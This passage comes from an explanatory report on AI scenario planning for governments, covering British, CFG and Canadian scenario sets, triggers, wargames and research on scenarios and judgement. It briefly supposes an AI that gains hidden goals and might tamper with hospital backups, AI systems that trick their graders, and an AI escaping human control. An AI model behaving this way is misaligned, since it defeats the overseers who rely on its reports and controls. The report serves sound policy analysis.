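| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict and broken supply chains | States compete but agree on standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI investments lose value, and defenders generally keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but freely downloadable models come close to the best ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. The 2029 attack fits Open Frontier best, because in that scenario AI can run cyber campaigns that last for weeks and criminal groups attack frequently.

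In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most of this work, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the systems that most users rely on, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. Take-Off has the most capable AI. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, and its developers, who are in an arms race with China, dismiss warnings.

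The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030. A 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. The scores are also rough. For example, Slow Burn scores 3 for access in the main text but 2 in an annex that compares the two editions. Planners can use the scores to see how two scenarios differ, but it would be a mistake to add or average them.

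Four of the five scenarios have a counterpart in the 2023 set, so the original 32 combinations still influence the result. Six uncertainties would give 64 combinations of extremes, or 15,625 if all five scores are possible on each axis. Five scenarios can cover only a tiny part of that range, so some questions can't be answered with them. Take-Off is the only scenario that scores above 3 for capability and the only one that scores 1 for security. If a hospital plan fails in Take-Off, the ministry can't tell whether the cause was extreme capability or poor security. To find out, it would have to write another version in which equally capable AI does what its operators want.

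### Why the British government does nothing in them

GO-Science leaves new UK government policy out of its scenarios so that officials can use them to test policies, even though it called such inaction implausible in the 2023 set. Suppose the ministry is considering a law that requires hospitals to keep separate backups. If Open Frontier already included that law, the hospitals in it might recover quickly from an attack, and the ministry could not tell how much the law had helped. A scenario without the law gives the ministry a baseline, though both outcomes it compares are imagined.

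The 2023 scenarios were gloomier because they left out policy. Most of the experts thought government action was necessary to control the risks and secure the benefits, so GO-Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario. A reader who skips the explanation might think GO-Science expected AI to go badly. The 2026 team added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to balance risks and opportunities.

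Augmented Growth also shows how hard it is to leave one government's actions out of a scenario. In that scenario, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain, as one of the Five Eyes, has presumably signed the agreement. Officials who want to test a policy of seeking such standards can't use Augmented Growth as their baseline, because the policy has already succeeded there.

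### CFG's 512 combinations

CFG used morphological analysis on a larger list. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its team collected 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine. It tried to choose factors that did not cause one another and that were neither too remote from AI nor mere consequences of other factors. The team excluded a Chinese move against Taiwan as too remote, because it would mainly matter through its effects on chip supplies and on the rivalry between the US and China. It excluded job losses as a consequence of another factor, since they depend largely on what AI can do by itself.

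Each of the nine factors became a yes-or-no question with a definition.

| Factor | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably perform common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | Agents could make AI research and development at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
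| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 calculations |
| US–China race | Both governments have launched big projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage |
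| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on powerful models |

The team looked at pairs and triplets of answers and threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. CFG describes four exclusions:

- no automated research and no scalable alignment
- a US–China race without automated research
- a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead without a safety agreement
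- powerful open models without large-scale misuse

It is possible to work out how much these four rules remove. The first two share a factor, and together they leave five of the eight possible answers on research, alignment and the race. The rule about the front-runner leaves seven out of eight, and the rule about open models leaves three out of four. No rule restricts useful agents, so both answers remain. The total is

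5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

The team then reduced the remaining 210 combinations to about ten storylines, mostly by judgement, so someone repeating this step might not get the same set. They grouped futures that would lead to similar decisions and asked which groups were essential for a policymaker to consider. If changing one answer made little difference to the story, they did not write a separate one.

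Twenty experts from outside industry then commented on the drafts. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of the experts suggested that the countries might settle into a long, tense standoff instead. The Arms Race scenario now has two endings, Hot War and Multipolar World. The other four final scenarios are The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy and Take-off.

### An arms race without automated research

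The rule about the arms race removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the original list. CFG reasoned that AI would probably not become a national-security priority without the exponential gains that automated research could bring.

Governments lose interest in technologies that disappoint them. In CFG's Plateau scenario, talk of an arms race fades once defence analysts stop expecting AI to give either side a decisive edge. The experts GO-Science consulted also associated poor cooperation with high capability.

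Governments can start a race out of fear, before the technology exists. The United States launched the Manhattan Project largely because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near success. CFG's definition of a race requires only that both governments have launched big projects, for example by investing more than $10 billion. Two worried governments could meet that definition by acting on a rumour.

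CFG's own Arms Race story also gives a different cause for the race. In Özcan and colleagues' account, the American project begins in 2026 after a company shows officials a model that has found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. China discovers the project and starts its own. Neither decision depends on automated research, so if progress stalled the following year, both governments would be running huge secret projects in a future that the rule excludes.

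GO-Science's Open Frontier also comes close to that future. In this scenario, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, and capability gets the lowest score. Yet the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres, states attack one another's computers, and a conflict in East Asia limits the supply of chips. The match is inexact because AI that only speeds up research might still pass CFG's threefold test.

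It is therefore unsafe to assume that the excluded scenario can't happen. Leaving it out to keep the set short is easier to defend, but the health ministry would miss a future it ought to consider. Two governments in a race would have strong reasons to collect software flaws and keep them secret, and hospitals would go on running the flawed software.

### Where the surprises go

Scan results matter most at the beginning, when the team lists its uncertainties, because a factor that nobody lists can't appear in any combination. For example, if an insurer stops covering AI agents, the ministry might ask whether hospitals will still be able to buy insurance. Weak signals become useful again during the consistency check, because one well-documented case of two outcomes occurring together can refute the claim that they never do, even though it can't establish a trend.

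The same check can remove wild cards. GO-Science dealt with this in 2023 by keeping ten wild cards outside the scenarios, two for each critical uncertainty, so that officials could use them as shocks. One was a security breach that released the leading company's models to everyone. Another was superintelligence, which the office considered possible but not likely by 2030. Three years later, one of the main scenarios, Take-Off, included something close to superintelligence.

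Teams can safely delete combinations that contradict themselves, but not those that only seem unlikely, because foresight is supposed to prepare people for events that seem unlikely today. CFG's rule about the front-runner shows how teams can confuse the two. Unless there is a safety agreement, the rule excludes every future in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while the Americans are less than a year ahead of the Chinese. These conditions seem contradictory, but they are compatible under CFG's definitions if the front-runner is Chinese, because the best American developer is then behind. The rule therefore excludes futures in which a Chinese company takes a clear lead, although GO-Science says that slower progress could make it more likely that China overtakes the US.

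Taken literally, the rule about alignment has an even odder result. It removes every future with neither automated research nor a reliable way to control very advanced AI, which was the situation when CFG finished its work in April 2025. CFG explains that alignment matters less if AI research is not automated, but that is a reason to ignore alignment in those futures, not to remove them. It can't have applied the rule literally, because AI systems in The Plateau still learn to trick the software that grades them. The printed code for the rule about open models is also the opposite of its explanation. These problems don't ruin the scenarios, but they suggest that an outsider should check the elimination rules before anyone relies on them. CFG deserves credit for publishing the rules, which makes such a check possible.

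Small risks of error also add up. If each of four rules has an independent 5 percent chance of excluding what actually happens, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 percent. A team could reduce this risk by deleting only contradictory combinations and listing those that merely seem unlikely. It could then draw at least one scenario or wild card from that list, which would take little extra work because the list already exists.

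Users may narrow the set further. According to the Government Office for Science, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability when it adapted the 2026 scenarios, and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. These suit a department that wants to know how the health system would use and govern advanced AI. But the department dropped Open Frontier, in which freely downloadable models give attackers the advantage, so the adapted set is a poor guide to the attack of 2029.

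### One detailed story, or several

Some writers skip the combinations and tell one story in detail. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 looks like", a blog post that describes the following years one by one. He later led *AI 2027*, a more elaborate story of the same kind. CFG contrasts the 2021 post with sets of scenarios that branch in several directions. It also drew on the post for some early ideas about which factors to track, including the supply of computing power.

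A list of combinations describes only the end state, so the writer has to work out the events that led to it. If attackers take over a hospital's AI agents in 2029, somebody must have given those agents access to patient records in 2027 or 2028, and the writer has to decide who did it and why. Adding dates also exposes contradictions that a pairwise check would miss. For example, a country can't depend in 2028 on a chip factory that takes five years to build if construction began in 2026.

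However, a single story follows only one path. If events could go one of two ways in each of five years, there are 32 possible paths, and a ministry that prepares for one may do badly on the others. A story can reveal a weakness, such as the shared password system, but it can't show whether the remedy would work in other futures. Convincing detail also encourages readers to treat the story as a forecast.

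CFG combined the two forms. Its scenarios run year by year, and some share an opening and then split at a particular event. In The Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last, very expensive attempt in 2027 to train a much better model. In one ending, A Bright Winter, the new model is only slightly better, investors leave, and AI becomes cheap and ordinary. In the other, Decentralised Mayhem, the attempt succeeds. A rival soon releases a model of similar ability for anyone to download, a research group removes its safeguards, and a wave of ransomware hits retailers, delivery networks and local governments. The shared opening lets readers see which event caused the outcomes to differ.

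Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, drew on 20 insights from an earlier report and on conversations with AI experts and officials to write the four scenarios in *Foresight on AI*. The scenarios have no axes or year-by-year plot. "AI everywhere all at once" is about constant monitoring, "Wired for connection" is about emotional ties to AI, and "Algorithms in the shadows" is about unreliable systems that nobody answers for. The fourth is "Automation's ripples and riptides". Comics, short stories and imaginary documents illustrate the scenarios. In one example, a mother learns from a school website that her son has just taken a 14-minute bathroom break, his third that day. In another, a father asks his AI assistant to find a pizza coupon and learns that it has paid with his biometric data.

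At least the first three could come true together, so they do not give a planner the contrasts that the British set does. They are better at showing slow, everyday harms, which lists of wild cards tend to omit and which are hard to picture from a score of 1 to 5. The health ministry could borrow the idea for its own scenarios. An imaginary discharge letter from 2029, with a mistake that no one at the hospital has the authority to correct, might start a better discussion than a score of 2 for security.

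## Testing plans against scenarios and watching for warning signs

Once the health ministry has a set of scenarios, its staff can check an existing plan against them (stress testing), work out the steps towards a future they want (backcasting), or prepare a response to an event they fear (contingency planning).

| Method | What the ministry starts with | What its staff do | What they end up with |
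|---|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | A draft plan and a set of scenarios | Work out how the plan would perform in each scenario | A stronger plan, with clearer assumptions and points at which to adapt it |
| Backcasting | A description of the future they want | Work backwards from that future to today | A dated series of steps |
| Contingency planning | An event or scenario that would do serious harm | Decide who would do what, and obtain in advance whatever they would need | A response they can start at short notice |

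### From scenarios to plans

The Government Office for Science advises British officials to test a policy against all five of its scenarios. In each scenario, officials ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose from it, and what they should start, stop or change today. Suppose the ministry plans to install separate backups and train nurses to work on paper for a week. In Augmented Growth, many workers can't do their jobs properly without AI, so one training course may not be enough. In Transformation Economy, tax revenues are falling, and the finance ministry might cut the money for backups before any attack. In Take-Off, an AI with hidden goals controls critical systems and might be able to tamper with backups that AI manages.

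The ministry could respond by repeating the training every year, paying for the backups in advance and keeping one copy of the records that no AI can alter. The office suggests prioritizing actions that help in more than one scenario, such as the yearly training. People tend to be lenient with their own plans, so someone who didn't write the plan should test it.

In backcasting, officials first describe a future they want. For example, the ministry might want every hospital in 2030 to be able to keep its emergency department open for a week without computers. That requires a full rehearsal early in 2030 and working backups by the end of 2029. If backups take 18 months to install, the ministry has to order them by the middle of 2028. Those backups would come too late for the attack in spring 2029, so the ministry would do better to order them by the autumn of 2027, which means asking for the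 money in the next budget.

The Government Office for Science also asks officials to separate the steps they control from those they can only influence. The ministry can order backups, for example, but can only argue for international safety standards. Backcasting is less helpful when people disagree about which future they want, and a timetable that depends on one chain of events needs its own stress test.

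Contingency planning is for events that may never happen. To prepare for a cyberattack, the ministry could decide who may disconnect a hospital, print the phone numbers staff would need, and sign a contract with a company that restores damaged systems. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a Canadian workshop, distinguishes "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all scenarios, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Better defences against cyberattacks are a no-regrets action, while an emergency plan for shutting down an AI system that has escaped human control is a necessary bet.

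Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets actions and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AI may move too fast for this, so governments may have to carry out both as soon as possible. But some of their bets conflict, so a government could prepare them all but couldn't sensibly carry them all out at once. If AI stalls, they want governments to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles. If AI approaches human ability, they want international limits on overall adoption, if needed.

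### Choosing a plan without knowing the odds

A stress test often leaves officials with several plans, each of which does well in a different scenario. In this invented example, a ministry can wait, prepare in stages (doing the cheap work now and the expensive work when danger seems closer), or take full action early. AI progress may slow, continue at its recent pace or take off. The ministry gives each plan a payoff in each of these scenarios. The payoffs include costs, and higher numbers are better.

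A plan's regret in a trajectory is how far its payoff falls short of the best plan's. The table shows regrets in brackets.

| Plan | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 (0) | 3 (3) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Staged preparation | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |
| Full early action | 2 (6) | 6 (0) | 8 (0) | 6 |

If the ministry wants to keep its largest possible regret small, it should choose staged preparation, which is never more than 3 points worse than the best plan. This comparison does not require estimating how likely each scenario is.

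Now suppose the ministry's experts agree that the slow trajectory has a 90 percent chance and the other two have 5 percent each. The expected payoffs are

wait: 0.9 × 8 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.35

staged preparation: 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 5 = 5.95

full early action: 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.5.

Waiting is now the best choice on average. Someone who believes these odds and still prepares in stages gives up an average of 1.4 points to protect against the two less likely trajectories. That may be reasonable for a ministry that must avoid a disaster, but the ministry should make that decision about risk knowingly.

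As with the cost of the backups, a rough range for the probability of slow progress may be enough to choose a plan. If the continued and take-off trajectories are equally likely, staged preparation has the highest expected payoff whenever that probability is between about 27 and 67 percent.

Regret also depends heavily on which scenarios are in the set. Without the slow trajectory, full early action is at least as good as the other plans in every remaining scenario, so its largest regret is zero. Britain's health department dropped both slow-progress scenarios when it adapted the 2026 set, so a similar comparison using its version would favour early action before anyone had discussed how likely each scenario was.

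Adding a plan that nobody will adopt can also change which plan is chosen. Suppose someone proposes removing all AI from hospitals immediately, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 12. Its largest regret is 8, so the ministry rejects it. But the proposal raises the best payoff in the take-off trajectory from 8 to 12, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation to 7. The largest regret of full early action stays at 6, so the ministry now chooses that plan. Regret is a good way to find out where a plan would do badly, but it is risky to base the decision on regret alone.

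### Signposts and triggers

Staged preparation gets its 5 points in the take-off trajectory only if the ministry notices the take-off in time to finish the expensive work. The ministry therefore needs signposts to watch and triggers for reviewing the plan or acting.

A good signpost helps officials tell scenarios apart. Rising AI capability is a poor one, because the Government Office for Science expects it in all five of its scenarios. The gap between freely downloadable models and the best ones is more useful, since it is around 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario and much smaller in the Open Frontier scenario.

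In work for RAND, Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for revising plans that assume very advanced AI is a long way off. One is that AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. The other is that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first may already have happened, depending on what counts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's measurements, cited by the Government Office for Science, show that this length grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, models would have reached 80 hours, or two working weeks, by about autumn 2026.

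But officials might not accept success half the time as "completing" a project, or two weeks as "multiweek". The Government Office for Science also warns that this kind of test does not show that an AI system would be equally independent in other work. A ministry that has not settled such questions beforehand could spend months arguing about whether events have crossed its threshold.

The second trigger is even harder to observe. If AI writes all the code for an experiment but people choose which experiments to run, it isn't clear how much of the research AI has automated. Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to measure this, but expect them to be reluctant to share the results because of competition and possible regulation. Outsiders would have to rely on indirect and much less reliable evidence.

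### Making a trigger usable

A usable trigger is observable, timely and tied to a named action. "If AI becomes dangerous, we will review our defences" meets none of these conditions. The ministry could agree that if a government testing institute reports an agent breaking into a copy of a hospital network in at least five of ten attempts, the head of computing will order the backups within 30 days. The money should already be available, because otherwise the trigger will only lead to a dispute over the budget.

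Timing is difficult when a technology improves exponentially. Suppose that hospitals will be in serious danger once agents can complete 80-hour tasks (an invented threshold), that task length doubles every three months, and that backups take 18 months to install. Task length will double six times during the installation, so the ministry has to start when agents can complete tasks of only

80 hours / 2^(18/3) = 80 / 64 = 1.25 hours.

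If growth was steady, agents passed that level in about April 2025, when few finance ministers would have paid for backups on such evidence. By signing contracts and training installers early, the ministry could cut installation to six months. It could then wait until agents manage 20-hour tasks, which would give it another year of evidence before making the expensive decision.

The right evidence to watch also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond mainly to what models can do in tests, because a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments can base help for workers who lose their jobs on measured job losses and wages, but they must build the retraining and benefit systems in advance, which can take years.

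### How triggers fail

People may see that a threshold has been crossed and still not act. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional exams, outgrown tests that researchers expected to last for years and spread rapidly among consumers, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance at the time, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They therefore warn against "trip wires" that automatically start a response, and prefer to use indicators to guide a continuing assessment.

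This is weaker evidence against automatic responses than it seems. Governments had not promised to act at the listed milestones, so we can't tell from them what a prior commitment would have achieved. Officials can also hold a review and then ignore it. It would make sense to commit in advance to cheap, reversible steps, such as ordering equipment, and to require a review before drastic ones, such as disconnecting every hospital from its AI supplier.

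A trigger can also stop working because the measurement it relies on becomes unreliable. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI tests often saturate within two years, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to measure further progress. Developers may also tune a model to a particular test. Meta, for example, submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking. If a high score would bring regulation, developers instead have an incentive to make their models look weaker.

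Officials can reduce both problems by using several measures and keeping some test questions secret. They also need to check often. If a ministry reviews its triggers once a year, the length of tasks that agents can manage could double four times between reviews at METR's recent pace, for example from 12 hours to 192.

### Working through a scenario in a group

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a workshop on AI and national security in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers had combined five paths for AI capability, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. They selected five scenarios for 2030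 from the 30 combinations. Participants discussed the scenarios in small groups instead of acting them out.

The discussions exposed some assumptions that a written plan might have left hidden. One group considered a future in which only China had superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and could think of no benefits. Several members thought American control would be less dangerous because the United States was an ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some participants suggested hoping to stay on America's good side, but a country that relies on the alliance would want a better answer.

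Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that their main finding was the need to prepare for a full range of scenarios, including AI at or far above human level within five years. The organisers' choices partly determined this result. They deliberately favoured extreme scenarios, included superintelligence by 2030 in three of the five, and gave participants a background paper before the workshop. Participants also wanted early warning, and one asked which objective measures and milestones to use. The final recommendations call for "concrete metrics and triggers" but do not specify which to use.

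A discussion has another limit, because nobody plays the opponent. If hospitals install good backups, a real attacker may destroy them first, and in a role-playing game another player can do the same.

*Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), is a game of this kind. Its designers aim to make very powerful AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to students and to policy teams in governments and companies. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In each two-year turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

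*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, governments usually reacted to problems after they appeared. The global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Few games produced an agreement to slow AI or develop it jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader. Safety concerns never led a team to delay releasing its most advanced AI, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

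Some of these results follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is no surprise that governments fell behind. Three of the four researchers also ran the games and decided what players' actions achieved, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players came mostly from AI companies, think tanks, courses and student groups. The listed groups include no government body, though three are labelled only "other". The games therefore provide little direct evidence about how officials would behave.

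The players' refusal to delay is more interesting, because the rules allowed them to delay and many of them already knew about AI safety. But players lose nothing real by gambling on the last turn of a game that lasts four or five hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that the players, most of them American or European, were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, so China's general caution in the games may be unrealistic. A ministry can still use the results to look for weaknesses in its plans. For example, if a plan depends on an international agreement, the ministry should find out what would happen to its hospitals if one side cheated.

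### Evidence that scenarios change policy

The foreword to the 2026 British scenarios reports that officials across government have used the previous set to stress-test policies, but it doesn't name a policy that changed. The health department's adapted set is evidence that officials use the scenarios, but not that the scenarios changed any decisions.

A policy paper published by the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) cites the Canadian workshop in arguing that Canada should plan for human-level AI even if other countries build it. The paper presents the call to prepare as the conclusion of an exercise that the Privy Council Office co-hosted, which gives the call some official weight. However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota caution that their report does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations.

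None of this documents a scenario changing an AI policy. Such cases may exist without being public, because governments seldom publish the plans they abandon or explain why they abandoned them. Even when a policy changes after a workshop, officials may already have intended to change it. The health ministry could keep better evidence by recording its plan and budget before each stress test, then noting what it changed and which scenario prompted the change.

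## Whether scenarios improve judgement

Records like these would show that a scenario had changed the ministry's plan, but not that the new plan was better. People can learn something they had overlooked from a vivid story, or come to believe something unlikely. Researchers have tested for both effects since the early 1980s, often in small experiments with students.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

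In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios at work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent on average. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations at 0.47 percent on average.

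The answers are inconsistent because people rate an invasion and a break together as more likely than a break alone, even though every future with both events includes a break. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They think people treat the invasion as a cause and consider how likely a break would be after it, and that this fairly high probability raises their estimate for the two together.

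The error grows with the length of the story. If the attack of 2029 needs five steps, from the release of a powerful model to the failure of the hospitals' backups, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

0.8^5 = 33 percent.

A reader who finds every step likely will tend to find the story likely too, but it is twice as likely not to happen.

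Tversky and Kahneman also warn of the opposite error, which is that people underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. If a hospital's computers can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 4 percent chance, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.96^10, or 34 percent. That is about the same as for the five-step attack, but no single story describes it. A ministry that judges likelihood by how coherent a story is will therefore spend too much on the elaborate attack and too little on ordinary breakdowns.

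Some psychologists reply that people in these experiments may understand the words differently from the researchers. Someone who sees both options might take "a break" to mean a break without an invasion. That can't explain the Istanbul result because, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when they offered students a bet without mentioning probability. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it turns up whenever the longer one does, but 65 percent of those playing for real money chose the longer one, which looked more typical of a mostly green die.

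A stronger objection is that the Istanbul averages show the two groups disagreed, but not which was wrong. Forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break may have forgotten about Poland, in which case their 0.14 percent was too low and the story was a useful reminder. Neither event happened in 1983, but one year is too little evidence to tell whether the chance was nearer 0.14 percent or half a percent. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

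Comparing a story with the broader event can help people judge its probability. When another group of students saw an argument for each sequence of rolls, 76 percent recognised the correct argument. The ministry could similarly print the broader event at the top of each scenario, such as "hospitals lose their computers for a week, for any reason", and ask readers to estimate its probability first.

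### When the possibilities add up to 158 percent

Consultants often sell scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, since imagining other futures should make people less sure of the one they expect. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts, whose forecasts he collected over almost 20 years. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise from around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. The experts first estimated how likely Canada was to break up or stay together, and their probabilities added up to 100 percent, as they should. They then gave a probability to each of a larger set of specific futures, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of ill feeling. These probabilities added up to 158 percent on average.

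Rescaling the figures so that they total 100 percent again doesn't undo the damage. In an invented case, an expert starts with an 85 percent chance that Canada stays together and a 15 percent chance that it breaks up. She then imagines five separate ways for it to break up and finds each of them 15 percent likely, so her total is 160 percent. After rescaling, the chance of a break-up is

75 / 160 = 47 percent,

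about three times her first estimate, although she has learned no new facts about Canada.

Tetlock distinguishes hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many small ones. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the exercise affected them most. Their probabilities added up to 209 percent, and after they corrected the total, they were only as accurate as the hedgehogs. Foxes who specialised in the subject were especially prone to the error, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's account for Econlib (2006). Caplan also reports that in Tetlock's exercise on the Japanese economy, imagining scenarios led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen.

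The loss of accuracy depends partly on how history turned out. Canada stayed together, so anything that made a break-up seem likelier was bound to make the forecasts worse. If Quebec had left, the same exercise might have looked like a success. Probabilities that add up to 158 percent are a mistake in either case. The ministry could guard against this error by asking people for probabilities before and after they read the scenarios, and requiring anyone whose estimate rose to name the fact or argument that raised it.

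### A test with random assignment

Scenario thinking seems to work better when people learn about this trap beforehand. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, 1,593 volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a set date. The researchers randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training.

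The scenario training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to imagine more futures and to use decision trees, but also not to overpredict change or let probabilities add up to more than one. The probability training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to avoid overconfidence.

Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2 because it counts both possible outcomes.) In the middle of a question's life, this group scored 0.40 with scenario training or with none, and 0.36 with probability training. The researchers kept only probability training for the second year.

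This is good evidence that scenario training can improve judgement, because people were randomly assigned to receive it and their forecasts were scored against what happened. But the benefit was small, and the training included warnings about probability as well as practice with scenarios. The questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, whereas most scenarios describe events years ahead.

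### Experiments on students and planners

Planners also want scenarios to help them question a favourite plan or change course in time, and a forecasting score can't capture these benefits. Management researchers have looked for them, but their results conflict on whether scenarios make people more or less confident. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins and market share after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Three years later Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates became more confident in forecasts for the next five decades.

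Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not, and Schoemaker's students knew more about their questions, which they had chosen themselves. Without a control group, we can't rule out that answering the questions a second time was enough to widen the ranges. Wider ranges are also an improvement only if the first ones were too narrow.

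Other experiments tested decisions instead of confidence. People show a framing bias if their choice depends on whether a treatment is described as saving 90 patients in 100 or as losing 10. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias among 252 graduate management students and improved their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have just worked through an elaborate method may well feel they decided better.

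Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a better measure by recording whether players in a business simulation switched to the winning strategy after their old one stopped working. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to switch. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy, which is a drawback because successful organisations may most need help. The game was also designed to reward switching. A second version, in which the old strategy remained the best, would show whether scenarios help people switch at the right time or only make them switch more often.

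Phadnis and colleagues studied this question with working planners in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that were choosing roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included company heads, transport managers and government officials, and the agencies planned to use their advice. In the first two workshops, participants judged each investment before the exercise, after a morning with one scenario, and after seeing all three or four scenarios.

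At an ocean port, scenarios led the experts to change 198 of 285 judgements by the end of the day, but their average confidence stayed at 81 percent.

More worryingly, experts in the morning session tended to move towards investments that suited the one scenario they had read. When they changed a judgement about such an investment, 63 percent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 percent of changes overall. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so an expert's advice apparently depended partly on which one they received. Some of this effect may be circular, because the same experts had voted on which investments suited their scenario. Even so, a minister who reads a single scenario on AI should probably read another before deciding anything. Experts who were already certain changed about 37 percent of their judgements after one scenario, against 71 percent for the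 whole group.

The third workshop came closest to testing what foresight is supposed to achieve. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 kinds of infrastructure, from border crossings to ports. The share of their choices that went to the least flexible option, building specific projects, fell from 65 percent before the exercise to 50 percent afterwards.

The participants were experts considering real investments, so the result is more relevant to a health ministry than any experiment on students. But the workshops had no control group, and a day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have had the same effect without scenarios. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible, so participants could guess which answer a workshop on uncertainty was meant to encourage. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although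 they came from only 27 people. The investments have to serve for 30 years, so nobody yet knows whether the flexible choices were better.

### Companies seven years later

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, followed companies for long enough to look at results. In 2008 they surveyed 83 large European companies about how complex and volatile their markets were and how well developed their foresight was. They called the 36 percent whose foresight matched their needs "vigilant". By 2015 the vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16 percent, compared with 12 percent for their industries, and their market value had grown by 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for the whole sample. The profit figures cover 70 companies and the market value figures only 42.

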